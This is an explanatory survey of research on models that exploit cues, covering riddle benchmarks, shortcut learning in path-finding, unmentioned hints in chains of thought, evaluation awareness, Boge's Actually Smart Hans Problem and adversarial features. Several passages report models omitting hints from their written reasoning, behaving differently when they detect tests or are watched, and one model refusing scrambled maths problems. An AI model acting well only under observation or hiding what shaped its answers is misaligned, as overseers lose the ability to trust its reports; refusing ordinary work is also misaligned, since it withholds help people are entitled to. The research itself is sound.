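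Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. In about nine out of ten of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had invented a trick. Models were also more likely to get an altered riddle wrong if they could recite the original from its opening words, so knowing the famous answer made them less accurate. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and they had to explain their answers in one sentence, so the scores don't measure how well they could do with time to reason. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed the change.

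In the standard Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, the contestant should switch doors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models still recommended switching in a version where that was wrong. Misleading wording can also cause errors in models that reason. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, both for models that reason by default and for those that don't.

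A lower score on altered questions may have other causes, though. GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and concluded from the lower scores that models were not really reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models from that earlier study and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for half of those eight cases. The re-test used only 100 original problems and could have missed small effects, but its results give little support to a claim about language models in general.

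Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled the text of competition problems without changing the mathematics, for instance by reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% for a small open model, Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Nemotron-7B's drop is also hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to unscramble the text and never reached the mathematics.

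### Learning from the correct answer so far

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the question and the correct answer up to that point. In use, it predicts each token from the question and its own earlier output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that this difference can stop a model from learning a simple task.

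The task uses a graph, which is a set of numbered points, called nodes, with connections between them. Several paths of equal length lead out from a start node and never meet again. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a goal node, which is the end of one of the paths. It must write out the path from the start to the goal.

Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 18, and the connections are 12→5, 9→4, 7→3, 4→18, 7→9 and 3→12. One path runs 7, 3, 12, 5 and the other runs 7, 9, 4, 18, so the second is correct. During training, the model has to make these predictions:

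| Correct answer so far | Next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | Trace the path back from 18 |
| 7, 9 | 4 | Find the connection that begins with 9 |
| 7, 9, 4 | 18 | Find the connection that begins with 4 |

After the first choice, each node has only one connection leading away from the start. The model can look up that connection without considering the goal, because the part of the correct answer it has been given is already on the right path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat.

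The lookup fails on the first choice, because two connections begin with 7. To choose correctly, the model has to work backwards from 18 to 4, from 4 to 9, and from 9 to 7. The later nodes in the correct answer could have helped it learn this, since predicting 4 from the goal alone would teach it the first backward step. But once the model can predict those nodes by looking them up, its error on them is close to zero, so training on them no longer helps it learn a better method.

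The only useful signal left is whether the first node is right, which gives no credit for partial progress. If one step of the backward trace is wrong, the trace ends at an arbitrary node, so a procedure with one mistake scores no better than one that is wrong throughout. If the model has to combine l steps, each with c candidate operations, training must find the one correct combination out of c^l. With five steps and 10 candidates for each, that is 1 in 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

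Models of two designs, Transformer and Mamba, learned to fit the answers for 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of paths. Picking a path at random would give the same result.

To check that the models relied on the lookup, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node instead of the correct one. In nearly every setting, the models then followed the path from that node to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Hans likewise kept tapping for as long as the questioner stayed bent over.

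They also changed the training in two ways. In one version, they replaced the earlier steps of the correct answer with a meaningless token, so the model could not use them to look up the next step. The task then usually became too hard for the models to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs they learned to solve new examples, including the first step. In the other version, the model wrote the path backwards from the goal, and even small models learned the task.

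The backward version shows that the models could solve the problem, but it removes the difficult choice, so it cannot show that the lookup caused the failure. The version with the meaningless token is better evidence that it did, although it worked only sometimes. A follow-up paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), nonetheless accepts it as further evidence against teacher forcing.

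More training data would not help, because the lookup works on every example. This failure also differs from small mistakes building up over a long answer. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned the right method. The path-finding models go wrong at the first choice because they never learned how to make it.

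The experiment used small models that had to give the path immediately. A model that first wrote out the backward trace as part of its reasoning would need only lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to tasks such as writing stories, where an author has to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they did not test this.

### Hints about the answer

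People also put cues into prompts, for instance by mentioning the answer they expect. Researchers test whether a model follows such cues by asking it the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer much more often than it would by chance, the hint probably caused the change.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) describes experiments that place a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. For spatial problems that a model had always solved correctly, the researchers picked a random number between 0 and 100 as the wrong answer. Because the number is arbitrary, a model that repeats it has almost certainly taken it from the prompt.

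Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a hint changes the answer, the chain of thought should include it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used hints planted in the question without mentioning them. To someone who read only the reasoning, the model would seem to have solved the problem on its own.

A chain of thought can mention a hint without admitting to using it, so searching for mentions is not enough. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three other language models judge whether the written reasoning depends on the hint. They answer "yes" if the tested model treats the hint as evidence or defers to it, and "no" if it mentions the hint but then solves the problem independently.

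The rule makes sense only when the hint changed the answer. A model that checks a hint and reaches the same answer independently would get a "no", even though its description of its reasoning may be accurate. The judges also saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they would miss an admission that came later.

When a language model's written reasoning leaves out a cue that influenced its answer, the omission is not necessarily deliberate. Von Osten did not know that he was giving signals. The written reasoning is also text that the model generates, and training for correct answers does not specifically reward listing every influence on them.

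### Signs of being tested

A prompt can also reveal that the model is being tested, for example through multiple-choice options, an unlikely emergency or a company with an obviously invented name. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This ability matters most for safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would appear safer than it is.

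Companies usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions it while reasoning, which can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the later Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone relying on unprompted mentions would have thought that awareness was declining. Asking afterward has a weakness too, because the question may prompt the model to consider something that played no part in its earlier answer.

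Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this hidden awareness visible by training a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it detected a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The table compares the trained version with the original model on several sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Original model mentions being evaluated | Original model mentions a test question | Altered model adds § | Altered model adds § when told it is a test |
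|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.5% | 43.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (staged workplace dilemmas) | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The symbol nearly always appeared on exam-style questions, which are easy to recognise by their format. It rarely appeared on harmful requests, which matter more for safety, unless the prompt announced a test. It almost never appeared on the workplace dilemmas, even after an announcement, so its absence there is weak evidence of what the model had detected. The researchers also tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, but none of their methods worked reliably.

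A model that detects a test may not act on it, and the studies summarised by Donnelly and colleagues conflict on how much detection changes behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by adding statements about being tested to the models' reasoning or removing them. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of tests. This affected safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) also added and removed statements about being tested, using the reasoning of open models, but found at most small effects on the models' answers.

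These findings may not contradict each other, because the researchers studied different models and outcomes. A statement about being tested could affect whether a model breaks a rule without affecting how it answers an ordinary question. Editing the written reasoning also doesn't remove any awareness that the model leaves unwritten, so the awareness itself could have a larger effect than the edit does. Other work has found that models that mention tests tend to score as safer, but this is only a correlation, and a more cautious model might do both.

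*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) reports on 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2, 20 under each of five descriptions of who was watching. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of the models' vocabulary rose by 24.9% when they were told that university researchers were evaluating them, by 22.2% when they were told that an automated system was, and by 17.7% when they were told that researchers would watch but not evaluate them. The overall difference between the five groups was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.031). The experiment shows that a sentence about observers can change how a model writes, but it did not measure whether the answers were more accurate or safer.

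### When a model can also do the task

Hans could use only his questioners' movements, but many language models can use other information besides the cue. BERT could tell subjects from objects but ignored the difference on the HANS dataset, and the models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment used words such as "not" but could manage without them. Showing that a model uses a cue therefore doesn't show that it lacks the ability the test was meant to measure.

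Telling the two apart requires one set of questions without the cue and another in which the cue points to the wrong answer. A predictor like Hans does badly on both sets, while a model that can do the task but gives too much weight to the cue does badly only on the second. The riddles tested only misleading cues, so the models' score of 50.7% doesn't rule out that they can count from Friday to Monday when the question doesn't resemble a riddle.

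Evaluation awareness is less like the Hans case, because signs of a test need not contain any information about the right answer. A model may be equally able to refuse a harmful request whether or not it detects a test, but the concern is that it will refuse only when it detects one. Pfungst's method still applies if researchers can keep the request the same and change only the signs of a test, but they first have to know which signs the model is using. The path-finding models are much closer to Hans, because they could follow the right path once someone had put them on it but were guessing without that help.

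## The Actually Smart Hans Problem and functional concept proxies

In January 2020, a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that Google's AlphaFold had made people better at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence but had not directly increased their understanding of how the two are related. Later that year, AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold2, entered an international competition, where its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements in two thirds of the test cases.

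Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, opens with the Foldit remark and argues that such gaps between prediction and understanding may become common. He argues that neural networks develop internal parts that function in some ways like concepts, and that these parts explain much of the networks' success. Some of them may respond to features for which people have no concept, in which case scientists would have good predictions they could not understand.

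### What counts as a concept

Boge adopts a modest definition of "concept", under which many animals also have concepts, because a demanding one would exclude networks from the start. On this definition, a concept is a mental representation that stays fairly stable over time, that its owner can revise after new experiences, and that combines with other representations. We have reason to attribute concepts to a creature when they help explain what it can do.

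The philosopher Elisabeth Camp illustrates combination with an imaginary dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. A plausible explanation is that the first dog represents the other two dogs and the two roles separately, and can pair them in different ways. Camp also requires that an animal be able to represent things not in front of it, as when it finds a new route to a distant place.

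Having a concept also requires having a few related concepts. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked Alex, a parrot, how two objects were the same or different, for example in colour or shape. Alex could answer even about objects he had never seen before. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels took this as evidence of a "minimal semantic net". On their account, to have the concept "red", Alex also needs concepts of at least one other colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as "square" and "round". An object of either colour can have either shape, but it cannot be both square and round. A parrot that had only learned to say "red" when it saw red things would not have such a net.

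### Parts that do the work of concepts

Boge doubts that networks have concepts even in this modest sense, but he thinks they have something that often works as well, which he calls a functional concept proxy. A proxy fills only some of the roles of the thing it stands in for, the way someone can vote on your behalf at a company meeting without taking over the rest of your job.

Part of a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks, T, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T, but not in at least one task outside T. A concept's causal roles are its effects on what its owner does. For example, the concept "dog" leads a person to call a certain animal a dog and to expect it to respond to "sit". A classifier might sort photographs of dogs as well as a person does without having learned any connection between dogs and legs. Sorting would then be in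 T, and a task that depended on that connection would be outside it.

This definition is deliberately permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", but only because engineers designed it that way. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies during training. An early AI program by Patrick Winston also learned from examples and could describe what makes something an arch, but its programmers had supplied the relations it needed, such as "left of" and "supported by".

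A network may also use its proxies to succeed at tasks where people fail because they lack a suitable concept. These tasks make the Actually Smart Hans Problem possible, but they are hard to fit to the definition of a functional concept proxy. If nobody has the concept, we cannot compare its function with that of part of the network. We have to use a concept that people could have in future, which makes the comparison much harder to check than whether part of a network functions like the concept "tree".

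### Trees, doors and smudges

The evidence that proxies exist comes partly from image generators. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces pictures and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Their generators had learned to produce scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms.

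The researchers looked for units, small components of the network, that were active where a particular object appeared in a picture. For example, a separate program marked the trees, and the researchers measured how much the marked area overlapped with the area where a unit was highly active. A unit could be active near trees without producing them, so they also set groups of units to zero and generated the pictures again.

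*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later study, gives a figure for trees.

In that 2020 study, switching off the 20 units most specific to trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated church scenes, and the pictures still looked about as realistic. In conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could remove most of the people, curtains or windows by switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser.

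Boge compares this with Alzheimer's disease, in which a patient who loses a concept tends to fail at naming, sorting and defining the same item. The tree units have a causal role, as his definition requires, but the generator only produces pictures, so the experiment cannot show the loss across several tasks that makes the medical evidence persuasive. Nearly half of the tree pixels also remained, so the generator uses more than those 20 units to draw trees.

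He argues that the units are only proxies for concepts, since some produce meaningless faults, such as greyish-violet smudges in bedrooms. Someone who knows what a bed is would not connect it with smudges, so he concludes that the generator has learned correlations between patches of pixels. Bau and colleagues found 20 fault-producing units by eye and switched them off. In 72.4% of comparisons, people judged the altered picture more realistic than the original, compared with 49.9% when the researchers switched off 20 random units.

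This is weak evidence that the generator lacks concepts. Switching off the faulty units left the rest of the picture unchanged, so the smudges may have little to do with how the generator represents beds. There is also evidence that it has them. When the researchers switched on "door" units at a chosen spot in a church scene, a door could appear on a building, in a suitable size and style, but never in the sky or on a tree. The generator had therefore learned a connection between doors and buildings, and Boge denies that networks have concepts mainly because he thinks they lack such connections. He could reply that this connection is also just a correlation between pixels, and the experiment does not rule that out.

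### Particle masses that nobody supplied

Boge uses an example from particle physics to show that proxies help networks succeed. Detectors measure the energy and direction of the particles that leave a collision. Physicists use these measurements to calculate further quantities, such as the invariant mass of a particle that decayed too quickly to detect. If it decayed into two particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, its mass m follows from m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|², in units where the speed of light is 1. Many collisions with about the same m suggest that a particle of that mass exists.

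Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014), in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, trained networks to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. Some networks received 21 basic features, mostly measured momenta and angles. Others received only the masses physicists would calculate from those features, and a third group received both. The table gives their AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

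| Network | Basic features | Calculated masses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow (one hidden layer) | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the masses to the basic features raised the shallow network's score by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. The deep network had apparently extracted most of the useful information in the masses without anyone supplying the formula. Boge acknowledges that the difference between deep and shallow networks was smaller in a second test, which involved hypothetical supersymmetric particles.

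The deep network also scored higher with the basic features than with the masses alone, so the basic features contain useful information that the masses leave out. In a search with 100 interesting collisions among about 1,000 others, switching from the masses to the basic features would raise the expected strength of the evidence from 3.6 to 4.9 standard deviations. However, the extra information could be another quantity that physicists understand well but had not included, rather than something unreadable.

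Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, tested the importance of particular quantities by removing them from the data. Their networks had to distinguish electron–positron pairs produced by a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, from pairs produced by ordinary photons. The Z′ pairs cluster around one mass, while the photon pairs are spread smoothly over a wide range of masses.

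Their method, data planing, gives less weight to collisions with common masses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 Z′ collisions have a mass near the peak and 100 do not, while for photons the numbers are reversed. Each Z′ collision near the peak gets a weight of 1/900, and each of the others gets 1/100. The photon collisions get 1/100 near the peak and 1/900 elsewhere. Each kind of collision now has a total weight of 1 in each mass range, so the mass no longer helps to tell the two kinds apart. The researchers then train a new network on the weighted data.

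In the simplest version of the Z′, planing away the mass reduced the deep network's AUC from 0.989 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. In a second version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, which also affects the angles at which the electron and positron emerge. With the mass planed away, even a simple linear network still scored 0.627, so some other difference remained. The researchers found it in the two particles' rapidities, which describe their motion along the beam. Planing away both the mass and the rapidity difference reduced the deep network's score to 0.532. A deep network trained on the original data, with the mass as an extra input, had scored 0.990.

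Boge describes this as taking information away from a network after training, but Chang and colleagues trained new networks each time. Their results show directly which information in the data is useful, and only indirectly what the original network uses. If only the mass separates the two kinds of collision, a network that separates them almost perfectly must be using the mass, or something equivalent to it. But the experiment does not identify a part of the network that represents mass. Boge assumes that researchers could have found such a part and that switching it off would have reduced accuracy by the same amount, but nobody tested this.

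### A pendulum's two constants

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues looked inside a network they built, called SciNet. Its first half compresses observations into a few numbers. Its second half answers a question using only those numbers, so the numbers must contain all the information from the observations that is needed for the answer.

In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a simulated pendulum from the first five seconds of its motion and had to predict its position at some time in the first ten seconds. The pendulums differed in their spring constant, which mainly determines how fast a pendulum swings, and their damping factor, which determines how quickly the swings die away. SciNet could store three numbers, each in its own unit.

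SciNet's predictions were typically off by less than 2% of the pendulum's starting displacement. When the researchers plotted the three units' activity against the spring constant and the damping factor, one unit varied almost linearly with the damping factor and hardly responded to the spring constant. A second unit did the opposite. The third barely changed, so SciNet needed only two numbers. The researchers had not supplied the equation for a pendulum or specified which constants mattered.

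Boge considers the two units proxies for "damping factor" and "spring constant" because they serve the same function as those concepts in this task. The set-up helped produce this neat result, though, because the training method encouraged SciNet to store quantities that vary independently, and the researchers had varied the two constants independently. Iten and colleagues say that separating quantities that are correlated in the training data would require further methods.

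### From known features to unknown ones

Physicists already understood masses and spring constants, but they developed stranger concepts, such as spin and entanglement, only after going back and forth between experiment and theory for a long time. A network trained on poorly understood data might develop a proxy for something equally strange before anyone has the matching concept. Boge finds this more plausible because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. These examples suggest that networks use predictive features people do not notice.

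He sets three conditions for the Actually Smart Hans Problem. The features must be non-obvious or even inscrutable to people, present across large and complex data sets, and highly useful for prediction and discovery. When these conditions hold, scientists lack the concepts to understand why the network succeeds, and they cannot develop their own theories to advance the subject in the usual way.

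The second condition is too weak as worded, because a misleading hospital marker can also be present across a large data set. His earlier slides, *B1 Progress Report*, instead require features that are "well-generalising across data sets". The paper uses similar wording elsewhere, so he probably means this here too.

Scientists have made successful predictions without a theory before. Johannes Rydberg's formula described the spacing of spectral lines, the particular colours of light that atoms emit, before Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained it. Boge uses this case to show that fitting a formula is different from developing a concept. The case also shows that a formula can be readable even when no theory explains it. Physicists could read Rydberg's short formula, and it later influenced Bohr. A large network gives them no comparable formula to start from.

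How much these drawbacks matter depends on what people want from a predictor. Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that science ultimately aims to understand phenomena, whereas medical practice may aim to save lives. A reliable diagnosis could save lives even if it used an unreadable feature, but patients may refuse help they don't understand. He cites a conference where all but one of the attendees, when asked to choose, preferred a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death to an unexplained robot with a 2% risk.

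### Two questions about a feature

The Clever Hans problem and the Actually Smart Hans Problem differ in whether the feature the predictor uses generalises. In either case, people may or may not be able to read the feature, so there are four possibilities.

| | Feature works under new conditions | Feature fails under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read it** | The invariant mass of a decayed particle | A left-or-right marker on an X-ray |
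| **People cannot read it** | The Actually Smart Hans Problem | Traces of a particular scanner that nobody can identify |

A feature can move within the grid. Von Osten's head jerk started in the bottom row because spectators could not identify it, and moved to the top row when Pfungst described it. It stayed in the right-hand column because Hans still failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer.

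The bottom right cell is a reason for caution about strange features, because a network could rely on something that nobody understands and that is an accident of how people collected the data. Boge credits the philosopher Cameron Buckner with a similar distinction between inscrutable features that are artefacts and those that are real patterns only a machine can detect.

A test score does not show which cell a predictor belongs in. Suppose four predictors answer yes or no about 1,000 test images, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. Each predictor relies on a feature from a different cell, and all four features point to the right answer on the same 950 images, so the predictors give identical answers. At a new hospital, the two features in the right-hand column become random.

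| Feature the predictor relies on | Original test | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, generalises | 95% | 95% |
| Unreadable, generalises | 95% | 95% |
| Readable cue | 95% | 50% |
| Unreadable cue | 95% | 50% |

Testing at the new hospital reveals which two predictors rely on cues, but the other two still score the same. Testing at more hospitals would not separate them, because a feature can predict accurately whether or not anyone understands it. To find out whether a feature is readable, people have to identify it and try to understand it. Failure does not show that the feature is unreadable, since they may just have looked in the wrong place, as most of Hans's visitors did.

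### How far the examples support the argument

All the features that researchers identified in these experiments belong in the top row of the grid, because people have words for trees, doors, masses and damping. The experiments therefore show that networks can find useful features without being told about them, but not that any network has found one that people have no concept for. In the Higgs test, the information missing from the calculated masses may be an example, but nobody showed that it was unreadable. Boge presents the problem as likely but says that nothing about deep networks makes it inevitable.

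SciNet indirectly supports him, because the researchers could interpret its units only by plotting them against the right quantities, and they knew which quantities to try because they had written the simulation. Someone who had never heard of damping would have seen three sets of unlabeled numbers.

That person could still learn something. Iten and colleagues point out that researchers without a hypothesis can count how many numbers a network needs, or change one of them and see how the output changes. They tried counting with simulated measurements of quantum systems. The prediction error dropped as they let the network use more numbers, up to two for a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, and six for a pair, which is how many quantum theory requires. They learned how many numbers the description needed, but not what each one stood for.

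Changing a unit's activity might reveal more. If raising it makes the predicted swings of a pendulum die away faster, an observer with no concept of damping could arrive at one. This is easy to imagine for a pendulum with two constants, but it would be much harder with hundreds of interacting quantities, or when the output is as unfamiliar as the feature.

Another of their tests shows that readable units can also depend on the network's design. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later dates. It stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, much as in Copernicus's model. But the researchers had built in an idea of what a simple description looks like by allowing the stored numbers to change only by a fixed amount at each step, which suits planets moving steadily around the Sun. Iten and colleagues acknowledge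 that in more complex cases a network may find entirely new representations, and that it remains difficult to get physical insight from these. Boge adds that attempts to translate a network's features into readable variables have so far used data that scientists already understood well.

### Do networks have concepts?

Philosophers disagree about whether networks have only proxies. Buckner argues that image-recognition networks succeed because they abstract from examples in a distinctive way, which produces "conceptualizations". Freiesleben (2023) concludes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Developers can often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, so at least some of what the network learned must be general.

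Freiesleben is more sceptical that single units represent these concepts. To count as representing a concept, a part of the network must become active when the concept applies, and removing it must take away what the concept contributes to the prediction. Many supposed examples do poorly on both tests. An earlier study of image classifiers by Bau and others matched a unit to a concept when the image area that activated the unit overlapped the area showing the concept by as little as 4%, and even the best matches reached only about 30%. In a follow-up, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average. Freiesleben considers the work on image generators a strong step in the right direction because it tests what the units do.

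In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that we have no good general reason to believe a network's units or layers represent individual aspects of what it models. He compares networks to highly idealised scientific models, which can be useful even though many of their parts correspond to nothing in particular.

The Actually Smart Hans Problem can arise whoever is right. If networks have concepts, some may be concepts that people lack, and Boge agrees that this would cause the same problem. If the information is spread over many units, a feature may be harder to read because there is no single part to examine. Boge's definition allows for this, since a proxy can be any pattern of activity. The problem requires only that a network succeeds by using a feature that generalises and that people cannot understand, so someone who rejects all talk of concepts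 and proxies in networks can still accept that it might arise.

### Could the network explain itself?

Boge thinks the problem is worse if networks have only proxies, because a system with real concepts could probably teach them to us. A system with only proxies would probably give explanations that seem nonsensical, even when it had found something valuable. His example is PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that could write out its reasoning, and he mentions the worry that its successful explanations were cherry-picked.

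This prediction now looks wrong for language models. The leading models of 2026 write long, coherent explanations and solve competition mathematics problems. Many models handle both images and text, and Boge expected this kind of development to strengthen the case for attributing concepts to them.

The experiments with hints showed that a coherent explanation can still leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers could notice those omissions because they had planted the hints. With an unreadable feature, nobody would know what was missing. A fluent explanation in familiar terms could then mislead people more than the nonsense Boge expected, because with nonsense they would at least realize that they had not understood.

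His scientific examples also differ from language models in what they produce. AlphaFold2 outputs a protein's shape and the collider networks output a score, so neither offers an explanation. Scientists could ask a language model to study such a network, but it would be examining the network's features from the outside, just as they do, and they would still have to test its explanation.

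## Evidence that networks use predictive features people cannot see

Boge argues that networks use features nobody has words for, relying mainly on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that mislead a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known one, in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. Stickers on a stop sign have also made a network classify it as a yield sign.

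The panda example shows that the network relied on something people don't look at, but not whether that something is useful for recognising pandas.

### How a tiny change can have a large effect

Researchers who know a network's parameters can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect its answer. They shift every pixel a little in the direction that favours a wrong answer, recalculate and repeat, keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "truck", the usual limit is 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly when researchers search for the most damaging change within the limit.

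Small shifts add up because an image contains so many numbers: 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Suppose a predictor multiplies each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every number with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the total by about 3.1. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.06.

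This arithmetic doesn't explain why adversarial examples designed for one network often fool others too, sometimes into giving the same wrong label. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to pick up the same accidental noise from their training images, yet many researchers had assumed that each network was reacting to such noise.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks share the weakness because they learn the same genuine patterns. Their definitions use a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one.

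A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over inputs x with labels y is above zero, which means that f(x) tends to have the same sign as y. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary changes each input by whichever small, permitted δ makes y·f(x + δ) lowest. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

Suppose two features both have an average product of 0.6 with the label. A small change to the image can lower the first product by at most 0.2, to 0.4, so that feature is robust. If a small change can lower the second product by 1.0, to −0.4, that feature then predicts the wrong label. Nothing in standard training favors the robust feature, because the two features predict the labels equally well and nobody makes damaging changes to the training images.

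The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't mention people, although Ilyas and colleagues describe such features as incomprehensible to people and Buckner treats the two descriptions as equivalent. A faint stripe that a small change could erase would be non-robust even if people could see it with a magnifying glass. A non-robust feature also need not be a cue, since it might predict the label at every hospital in the world and fail only when someone deliberately tampers with the image.

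### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which no other features could help. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and altered its pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a chosen wrong class, such as "cat". They then labelled the picture "cat". They did this for every picture, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

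In one version, they chose each target at random, so the visible animal gave no information about the label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as always labelling dogs "cat". The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
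| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The scores in the bottom row are lower but are stronger evidence. With random targets, the alterations could have added a little visible information about the target class for a new network to use. With the fixed rule, the visible shapes predicted the training labels perfectly but indicated the wrong class in the test. A network that learned only that dog shapes mean "cat" would have called every ordinary dog a cat. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from something in the alterations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

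In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. The result also holds when the new network has a different design from the original. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on pictures altered using a single original network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as we would expect if both effects came from shared features.

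A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a network that was harder to fool. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a limit of 3 steps, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At a limit of 8 steps, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, which it could apparently build from images meant to exclude them.

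### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and a new network could not learn anything useful from them. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such examples, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with a fixed rule, about the same as guessing.

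These examples, called adversarial bugs, are also fragile when slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured. Those changes restored the original answer for about 86% of the bugs, but left the wrong answer in place for about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples.

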